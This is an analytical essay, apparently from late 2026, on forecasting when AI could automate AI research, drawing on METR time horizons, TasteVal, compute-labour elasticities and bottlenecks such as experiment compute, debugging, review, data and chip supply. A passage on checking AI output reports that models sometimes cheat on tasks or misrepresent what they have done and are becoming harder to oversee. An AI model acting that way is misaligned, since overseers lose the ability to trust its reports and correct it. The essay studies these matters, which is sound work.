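When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and gives a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because the tasks changed.

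The growth surprised people who follow it closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half the 24 hours forecast for December. A horizon of a working week in November is close to the top of Cotra's range.

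People call the trend a Moore's law for AI agents because of its regular doubling. In both cases, someone plotted a quantity on a logarithmic scale, found a nearly straight line and extended it, with no theory of how long the trend would last. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

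But an hour of human work is a less regular unit than the components Moore counted, which are much alike. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models, without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

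Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes growth up to early 2025 look faster than it was. The easy stretch can't explain the later growth, which was entirely above it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 3.7 months.

A blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results a computer can check. It forecast a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a large share of the available compute. The November figure of 3.6 months suggests that the slowdown hadn't yet come. The explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI warned that other work may not have seen the same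 gains.

### A forecast of 2033

In early 2026, a post on the online forum LessWrong used the trend to date recursive self-improvement. The argument had four premises:

1. The smallest significant improvement to an AI system is worth about one paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. Such a paper takes about a year of human work.
3. Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of one to two hours without correction.
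4. The length of task doubles every six months.

The post counted 14 doublings, or seven years, and so arrived at 2033.

Fourteen doublings are too many, because they multiply the horizon by 16,384. The post appears to use a calendar year, which has 8,760 hours and is 13.1 doublings above one hour. But METR measures working time, and a person works about 2,000 hours a year. Reaching 2,000 hours takes only 10 or 11 doublings, so the post's premises give 2031.

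The starting value is reasonable for a stricter standard, since it is for tasks that the model could do almost every time. It is lower than METR's 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, but with β at 1, the model's 80% horizon would be 1.3 hours.

Mythos Preview provides a later starting point. Its 50% horizon is 16 hours, so a year's work (2,000 hours) is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. The table gives the date for doubling times of 105 days (three and a half months) and seven months, then shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

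| Assumption | Doublings needed | Date at 105 days each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-hour project, 16-hour horizon in March 2026 | 7.0 | early 2028 | spring 2030 |
| Horizon was really 55 hours | 5.2 | autumn 2027 | spring 2029 |
| Horizon was really 8.5 hours | 7.9 | mid-2028 | autumn 2030 |
| Project takes 500 hours | 5.0 | summer 2027 | early 2029 |
| 80% success required (β = 1) | 9.0 | autumn 2028 | mid-2031 |
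| Start from 40 hours in November 2026 | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |

The doubling time matters most, moving the date in the first row by two years. A fourfold change in anything else, such as the length of the project or the starting horizon, adds or removes two doublings, which take seven months at the fast rate and fourteen at the slow one. So people who disagree about how much work a research project takes should still get similar dates if they agree on the growth rate.

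A more serious problem is the premise that one paper's worth of research amounts to self-improvement. A model that could write a good conference paper without help would contribute measurably to research, but models already do. Reaching this milestone wouldn't mean that the pace of progress would double, or that AI could do the work as cheaply as people.

The post also estimates how fast progress would then be, assuming that AI would produce one paper a week because the experiments take about a week. In the first version, output doubled weekly and reached a conference's worth of papers in about three months. A correction compared the single weekly paper with the roughly 20,000 that people publish at major conferences each year, and concluded that capability would take around a million years to double, or about a century on another reading. This slow result depends on the company running only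 one AI researcher. Twenty thousand papers a year is about 385 a week, so 385 copies, far fewer than companies can already run, would match the human output if they had enough chips for their experiments.

### Weak points in the measurement

Long tasks are expensive to test on people. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

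A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the forecast date for a whole research project by only about four months at the fast rate. ErnestScribbler names one possible bias in the growth rate itself. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case an ordinary expert would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, and horizons would have grown even faster than reported.

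Changing the tasks has a larger effect on the growth rate than changing the human times. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the recent speed-up may come from the choice of tasks.

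METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with records of how staff use AI at Google and at OpenAI, which published its figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index to extrapolate METR's 80% horizon to newer models, and got 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. The corresponding figures for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times lower) and 9 minutes at Google (177 times lower). Part of the gap arises because the companies weren't using the highest-scoring model. When the same models are compared, the figures for real work are 33 times lower at OpenAI and 41 times lower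 at Google.

If 12 minutes is the right place to start, a 2,000-hour project is 13.3 doublings away. Counting from autumn 2026, AI would reach it in mid-2030 with a doubling every 105 days, or in 2034 with one every seven months. Naam thinks even this rate is too fast, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

But an 80% horizon can be low for reasons unrelated to length, an objection Naam takes up in a reply to critics. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible, or too vague for anyone to satisfy. The model then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 1, its 94% horizon is a sixteenth of its 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon is a quarter of it. Impossible requests would therefore account for a factor of four in OpenAI's 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about eight, which would still delay the project by three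 doublings. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could ever have an 80% horizon.

Other critics object to the 50% threshold, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that growth in the 80% horizon seemed to slow after o3, while the 50% horizon kept growing at the same rate. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated recent 50% estimates.

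*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite complaint, that METR's estimates are too low, because people fail at long tasks too. It compares the models' success curves with those of METR's human testers and defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is at least as reliable as a person. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months and would reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. Human reliability is a sensible standard, but the growth rate is hard to interpret, because when two gently sloping curves lie close together, a small improvement in one moves their crossing point a long way. Once the model's curve is above the human one at every length, the horizon becomes infinite.

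### Is a project just a long task?

METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Repairing a complex system can be a long task if each fix exposes a new fault, because the next step then depends on everything learned so far.

A year-long research project takes about 2,000 hours of work. If the project can be split into forty 50-hour pieces, a model with a time horizon of about 50 hours could attempt each one, and AI might complete the project well before its horizon reaches 2,000 hours. But someone has to plan the pieces and notice when one goes wrong. If each piece has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all forty succeed is about one in 7,500. Even at 99% per piece, it is only about two in three.

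Other differences make projects harder than the horizon implies. METR compares its testers to new hires, who know little about the system they are working on. An experienced researcher would do the same work faster, so a year of their work could equal several years on METR's scale. Research projects also involve working with other people, while METR's self-contained tasks do not.

Carrying out a whole research project also takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in Kinniment and colleagues' update that cannot be scored automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks,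 and he welcomed the attempt to test models on them.

METR (2026) saw a similar split in Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, rating it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results but thinking it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The 2028 and 2030 forecasts therefore fit a year-long engineering project with a clear test of success better than a project in which someone must first decide what is worth doing.

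### Measuring research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure some of this judgment. They divide research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal sets the problem and tests the other two skills.

Claude Opus 4.8 always served as the coding agent, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison, and it was not told whether a human or a model was directing it. In a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on that text predicts new text, with each language counting equally. Since the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how much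 low-quality text to accept.

The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They were paid to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 tried each task six times.

The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours to reach their final score and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Doubling the multiplier has the same effect on a series of experiments as running each one twice as fast.

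GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03, o1's was 0.07, and Opus 5.5's was 2.3. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. Since then, it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

By contrast, the quality of the models' final results, measured against the expert's final score, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out. If an expert reaches 90% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest, a model whose score is always about 11% higher reaches the expert's final score in half the time. The three-month doubling is relevant to how much a company could save on experiments, but it is much weaker evidence that models will soon find results that experts cannot.

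Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 final submissions as tuning a known method, combining known methods, modifying one or inventing something. None of the submissions counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. Trying to invent a method may not be worthwhile with only forty hours on one chip.

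The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Models are gradually getting better at predicting the results of experiments. They have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by October 2030.

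Hiding the score cut Opus 5.0's efficiency roughly in half and cut the older Opus 4.5's to 40% of its normal value. The drops are similar, so there is no sign that taste is improving more slowly on problems without a clear score, but the comparison covers only two models.

When Jaffe and Sherburn assumed in the AI Futures Project's model that the recent trend would continue, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, improves as fast as the skills TasteVal does test. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer to testing that skill, and the models produced nothing on it that METR's staff could use.

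## Which bottlenecks delay the date or limit the speed-up?

Suppose AI takes over the parts of research that it does well and finishes them ten times as fast as people did. If those parts used to fill 70% of a research cycle, and the other 30% takes as long as before, the new cycle lasts 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 times as long as the old one. Research then runs only 2.7 times as fast. Amdahl's law, which kept the chip doublings from reaching infinity, gives the general formula:

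*Speed-up* = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times as fast that part runs. Even if AI did the 70% instantly, the whole cycle would run only 3.3 times as fast. Extending AI to 90% of the cycle, still at ten times the speed, would make the whole cycle 5.3 times as fast.

The law treats the slow part as fixed, but researchers can often work around it. While they wait for one experiment, they can plan the next more carefully, and may then need fewer experiments. Extra labour can make up for some bottlenecks much more than for others.

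### Ten times the labour on the same chips

A company can copy its AI researchers, but the copies have to share its chips for their experiments. Economists treat research as an output made from two inputs, here labour *L* and experiment compute *K*, and ask how well one can replace the other. The Cobb–Douglas function is the standard formula for moderate substitution:

*Research* = *K*<sup>γ</sup> × *L*<sup>1−γ</sup>

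For a company that spends its money sensibly, γ is compute's share of the research budget. If compute and labour each take half the budget, ten times the labour on the same chips produces 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2, times as much research. Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies research by 3.2 again, without limit.

A more general formula lets the ease of substitution vary:

*Research* = (γ*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

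The new quantity, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, where one can easily replace the other, and complements when σ is below 1, where more of one is of little use without more of the other.

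If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. If both inputs start at 1 and labour rises to 10, research output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or 1.8 times its starting level. This is Amdahl's law with *p* at 50%, so no amount of labour can more than double the output.

| Elasticity of substitution (equal shares) | 10× the labour | 100× the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
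| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | no limit |

In the earlier example of a doubled pace, algorithms had to deliver three years of normal progress in one. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal shares, that takes nine times the labour, which is the top of Cotra's range of four to nine. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, it takes a little under six times. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is impossible without extra chips, however good the AI researchers are.

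The gain from extra labour also depends on labour's share in the Cobb–Douglas model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, ten times the labour gives 2.2 times the research. With a share of about two thirds, as estimated for OpenAI, it gives 4.7 times. If the extra labour comes from running ten times as many copies, with a parallelism exponent of 0.75, the gain at equal shares drops from 3.2 to 2.4 times.

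Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that speed-ups could be substantial because progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers a tenth as fast. That slowdown is very likely, but it doesn't tell us much about adding researchers, because labour can be indispensable and still add little once the chips are busy. Under Cobb–Douglas, a tenfold cut in labour reduces research by 68%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut reduces research by 82%, but a tenfold increase in labour adds less than it does under Cobb–Douglas.

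### Reading the elasticity from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how AI companies responded as compute got cheaper. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They then examined how compute per employee changed with the ratio of wages to chip prices.

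The first version of the model uses research compute, measured in operations, as the input. It gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, so AI labour could replace a good deal of compute.

The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. The input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the training compute of its frontier models. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

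Both results come from the same trend, in which companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first version, compute was getting cheaper, but companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending still rose. Companies do this when compute can easily replace researchers. In the second version, the input is near-frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive because frontier models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without them.

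Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely. The first estimate is also less stable. It falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way, which would make labour and compute weak complements.

The weakest input is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Epoch AI's 10% figure for OpenAI's final training runs that year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on those runs. Both estimates could be wrong if the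 true ratio changed over the years, though an error of the same factor throughout would not affect the elasticity.

Companies other than OpenAI also spend heavily on experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they prepared to go public. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares those figures with the estimated cost of training their published models, and final training took less than half of the spending at all three companies. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training than OpenAI, perhaps because companies that can learn from the leaders need fewer experiments, but Epoch AI notes that Z.ai did not.

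Large budgets for experiments show that companies value them, but companies would value them at any of the elasticities in the table. Which of the two versions is right depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Whitfill and Wu illustrate this with a company whose research compute equals that of one frontier training run. It can run one full-size experiment or, if small-scale results carry over, learn from a thousand experiments a thousandth of the size. If AI researchers get better at extrapolating from small runs, they can learn more with the same chips.

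Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but they may learn less and less from small experiments about what works as frontier models grow. Chan and colleagues add that more efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training by the same proportion.

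In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, better judgement saved Claude Opus 5.5 more than half the chip time, which is some direct evidence that judgement can substitute for chip time. But those tasks used a single chip, and a model might save less on experiments that need thousands of chips.

### Methods that only pay off at scale

Small experiments may also mislead. By one well-known estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the algorithms responsible. In a small model, they replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

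Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so all the changes together made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as a pre-2017 design, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested improvements, the total gain for small models stayed under a factor of 100.

Most of the missing progress came from two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, the advantage is about 350-fold. The other change, in 2022, was a better balance between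 model size and the amount of training text, which multiplied the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

A developer who had stayed at the smallest scales would have gained perhaps 20-fold from better algorithms over the decade, while Moore's law gives a 32-fold gain over ten years. So the claim that algorithms improve much faster than hardware may be true only for developers that keep buying more hardware.

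Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may be one old idea, the Transformer, becoming more useful as compute grew. A series of ever-larger modern models appears to get 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but against an ordinary Transformer it shows a single twofold gain and no improvement after that. This matters for any forecast in which AI improves its own algorithms on a fixed set of chips, because compute would not be growing. A method that helps only at large scale is also hard to discover without large experiments, which supports the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model.

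Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. A company with 100 units of compute and algorithms of quality 50 has a capability of 5,000. Doubling the quality to 100 doubles the capability, but any further improvement has no effect until the company increases its training compute.

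They also reasonably reply that companies may have found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do now. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. The historical evidence is also thin. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate to frontier scale. Their study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

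### The length of a training run

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and faster thinking doesn't shorten it. Suppose a new model takes nine months of research and three months for the final run. If AI does the research ten times as fast, the cycle takes 3.9 months instead of 12. However fast the research gets, a company can't release more than four such models a year.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have also been getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A company that waits can start with better chips and methods, and overtake one that started too early. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in training compute would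 fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, if they can get them.

Companies can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model with further training or better tools, instead of training a new one from scratch. More efficient methods also shorten the training run needed to reach a given capability, so tripling efficiency cuts a three-month run to one month. But a company in a race would be tempted to train for the full three months to get a better model. Each generation would then improve more but arrive no sooner. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much these workarounds can help.

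### Faults that models can't fix

Anthropic's crashing training jobs showed that a model can repair infrastructure much faster than people. Debugging can still be a bottleneck, however, because models fail at some of the hardest cases. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues found that earlier models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to speed something up, but rarely solved complex debugging problems.

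A fault in a training run can delay all the work that depends on that run. Suppose AI does 95% of a project's work in almost no time, but people have to do the other 5%, which is finding the few faults. The project can then go at most twenty times as fast, and it will go slower than that if the people who understand the system are busy elsewhere.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. In the model, better technology lets each chip do more AI research work and separately reduces the share of human-only tasks. Only the reduction in human-only tasks removes the bottleneck. This fits Amdahl's law, where raising *p*, the share of the work that is sped up, eventually matters more than raising *s*, the speed-up of that share. The model leaves out compute shortages, so it is too optimistic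 about a company that has automated every task but has no spare chips.

The speed-up is also limited when AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose two parts each account for half the cost of a run, and AI makes one of them free. The run then costs half as much, and further work on that part can't reduce the cost any more. Some parts can also improve only so far. Software that uses a chip at 50% of its rated speed can at best become twice as fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, argues that much optimization work has this kind of limit, and that a good deal of it merely restores efficiency that companies lose each time they move to new or larger sets of chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI research to produce "growth spurts", which slow down when improving the easy component no longer helps much.

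### Checking what AI produces

People have to check AI-written work, so the more AI writes, the more they have to check. Suppose engineers used to spend a fifth of their time reviewing code. If they now spend all their time reviewing, they can check five times as much. Beyond that, extra code waits for review, or the company reviews it less thoroughly.

Companies appear to be choosing less supervision, at least for some work. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Reducing supervision removes a delay but is risky, because models sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. Other models could check the work faster than people can, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say recent models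 have become harder to oversee.

Research ideas have the same problem as code. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two researchers said that AI can easily produce many ideas but that it is hard to tell the good ones from the bad. One said that many ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable. If testing an idea is the only way to tell whether it is good, compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. One reason self-improvement might fizzle out, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), is that companies may be unable to scale up feedback and evaluation fast enough at the quality they need.

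### Data

Better data has probably contributed more to AI progress than the word "algorithms" suggests. Training a model that matches GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs $73 with an open project called nanochat, a fall of about 600-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
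| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software optimizations | 2.5× |
| All four multiplied | 600× |

These factors are guesses, chosen to be consistent with the total. But a large gain from data is plausible, because GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat trains on carefully selected educational text. A developer can get the full gain from filtering text only once.

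Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that outperform them. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems where a computer can check the answer, because models learn from their own attempts.

An agent doing AI research can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved, while in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to stop AI from improving at AI research than to leave it much weaker in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, in which models rapidly get better at optimizing algorithms but not much better at most economically valuable work.

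### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which Epoch AI estimates is growing faster than computing power. Companies can therefore add research agents faster than they can add compute for the agents' experiments, so the bottleneck is likely to shift towards compute for experiments.

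The leading companies have grown faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of that supply. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadruples each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's triples each year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

AI companies can't quadruple their spending on computing power every year for long. If performance per dollar also rises 49% a year, that spending buys about six times as much computing power each year as the year before. A company that started with a tenth of the world's AI compute and grew at that rate, while the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, would own all of it in less than three years. Epoch AI expects the top companies to take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their growth will depend on how fast the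 world makes chips.

Making more chips would take more money, and spending is already very large. Bogaart and colleagues put capital spending by the large technology companies they track at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, and project over $1 trillion for 2027. If spending kept rising by 11% a quarter, it would grow about 52% a year. Combined with the gain in performance per dollar, that growth would buy about 2.3 times as much computing power each year, close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI measures in chip sales. If spending instead tripled every year from $1 trillion, it would reach $27 trillion after three years, nearly the size of the US economy.

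Revenue has kept up with spending so far. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in a single quarter. The report adds that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by even 100% a year. If revenue growth slowed to that rate, the companies could keep tripling their compute budgets only as long as investors paid the difference.

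Power and building sites may also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. That is a little over half of what the large companies spent in one quarter, so cancellations have not yet slowed total spending much. They could matter more if they delay the largest sites, where a company would run its biggest training jobs.

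### How much a compute slowdown would delay the forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time-horizon trend. In their model, time horizons depend on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as experiment compute allows. Because time horizons and compute had both grown steadily since 2019, their growth rates must be proportional. If compute grew half as fast, time horizons that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen months.

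They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. Each doubling of compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%, though the gain was slightly smaller for the largest models.

For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The delays are long:

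| Milestone | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-week horizon at 50% success, with returns that diminish | about 7 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | about 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because models have to make more of the progress towards them after the slowdown begins. The second row covers the case where the slight levelling-off in the test is real, so each increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the last.

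These dates now look much too late. Even without a slowdown, a seven-month doubling time would take the horizon from GPT-5's 2.3 hours to a 40-hour week only at the start of 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reached that length in autumn 2026. Compute did not speed up enough to explain this. OpenAI's budget roughly tripled in 2026, which buys about 4.5 times the computing power, while a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. Changes in METR's tasks may account for some of the difference, but strict proportionality between compute growth and horizon growth has probably failed.

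The mechanism can still delay the date, especially if progress is slow. In the previous section's example, horizons grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to the 2,000 hours needed for the project. If the doubling time is three and a half months and rises to seven at the start of 2028, the date moves from mid-2028 to the end of that year, because most of the doublings happen before the slowdown. If it is seven months and rises to fourteen, the date moves from early 2030 to early 2032.

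Whitfill and colleagues also assume that labour, whether human or AI, never limits algorithmic progress. Accounting for human researchers hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the assumption rules out feedback in which AI labour speeds up its own improvement, so the model can't be used to argue that such feedback won't happen.

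### Which bottlenecks come first

A bottleneck can delay the date when AI could do all of the research, limit the speed of progress after that date, or both.

| Bottleneck | Postpones full automation? | Limits the speed afterwards? | Could AI relieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | only indirectly | yes, severely if substitution is poor | partly, by learning more from small experiments |
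| Length of training runs | only indirectly | yes | partly, by improving existing models |
| Debugging | yes | not once models can do it | yes |
| Human review | yes | yes, while people insist on it | yes, if AI reviewers become reliable |
| Data | less for AI research than for other fields | mostly in fields without quick checks | partly, by generating its own |
| Chips, power and money | yes, by slowing the improvement of models | yes | slowly |

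A shortage of compute for experiments doesn't directly postpone research automatability, because the test compares AI with human researchers who have the same shortage. But it can indefinitely postpone a doubling of the pace of research. Debugging and review can postpone automatability while barely affecting the pace. If there is even one kind of fault that only people can find, AI fails a test that requires it to do the research without them, even if such faults delay the company by just a few days a year.

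These bottlenecks also tend to ease late. An AI that predicts the results of large training runs from small ones would reduce the shortage of experiment compute, but by the time a company can build that AI, the shortage will already have caused much of its delay. Physical supply will probably be the last constraint to ease. A large new data centre takes two years to build, and a company whose research suddenly accelerates will spend most of that time limited to the chips it has already ordered.

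## When would AI progress start to sustain its own acceleration?

A company with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips can keep speeding up its AI progress only if each improvement to its models brings the next one sooner. Better models speed up research, but each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates if the speed of research grows by a larger factor than the amount of research required.

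### Three factors and one threshold

Cunningham and colleagues express this comparison as a condition with three factors, each of which a company could in principle measure. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

1. Better algorithms make the next model more capable. The *response of capability* is the percentage by which capability rises.
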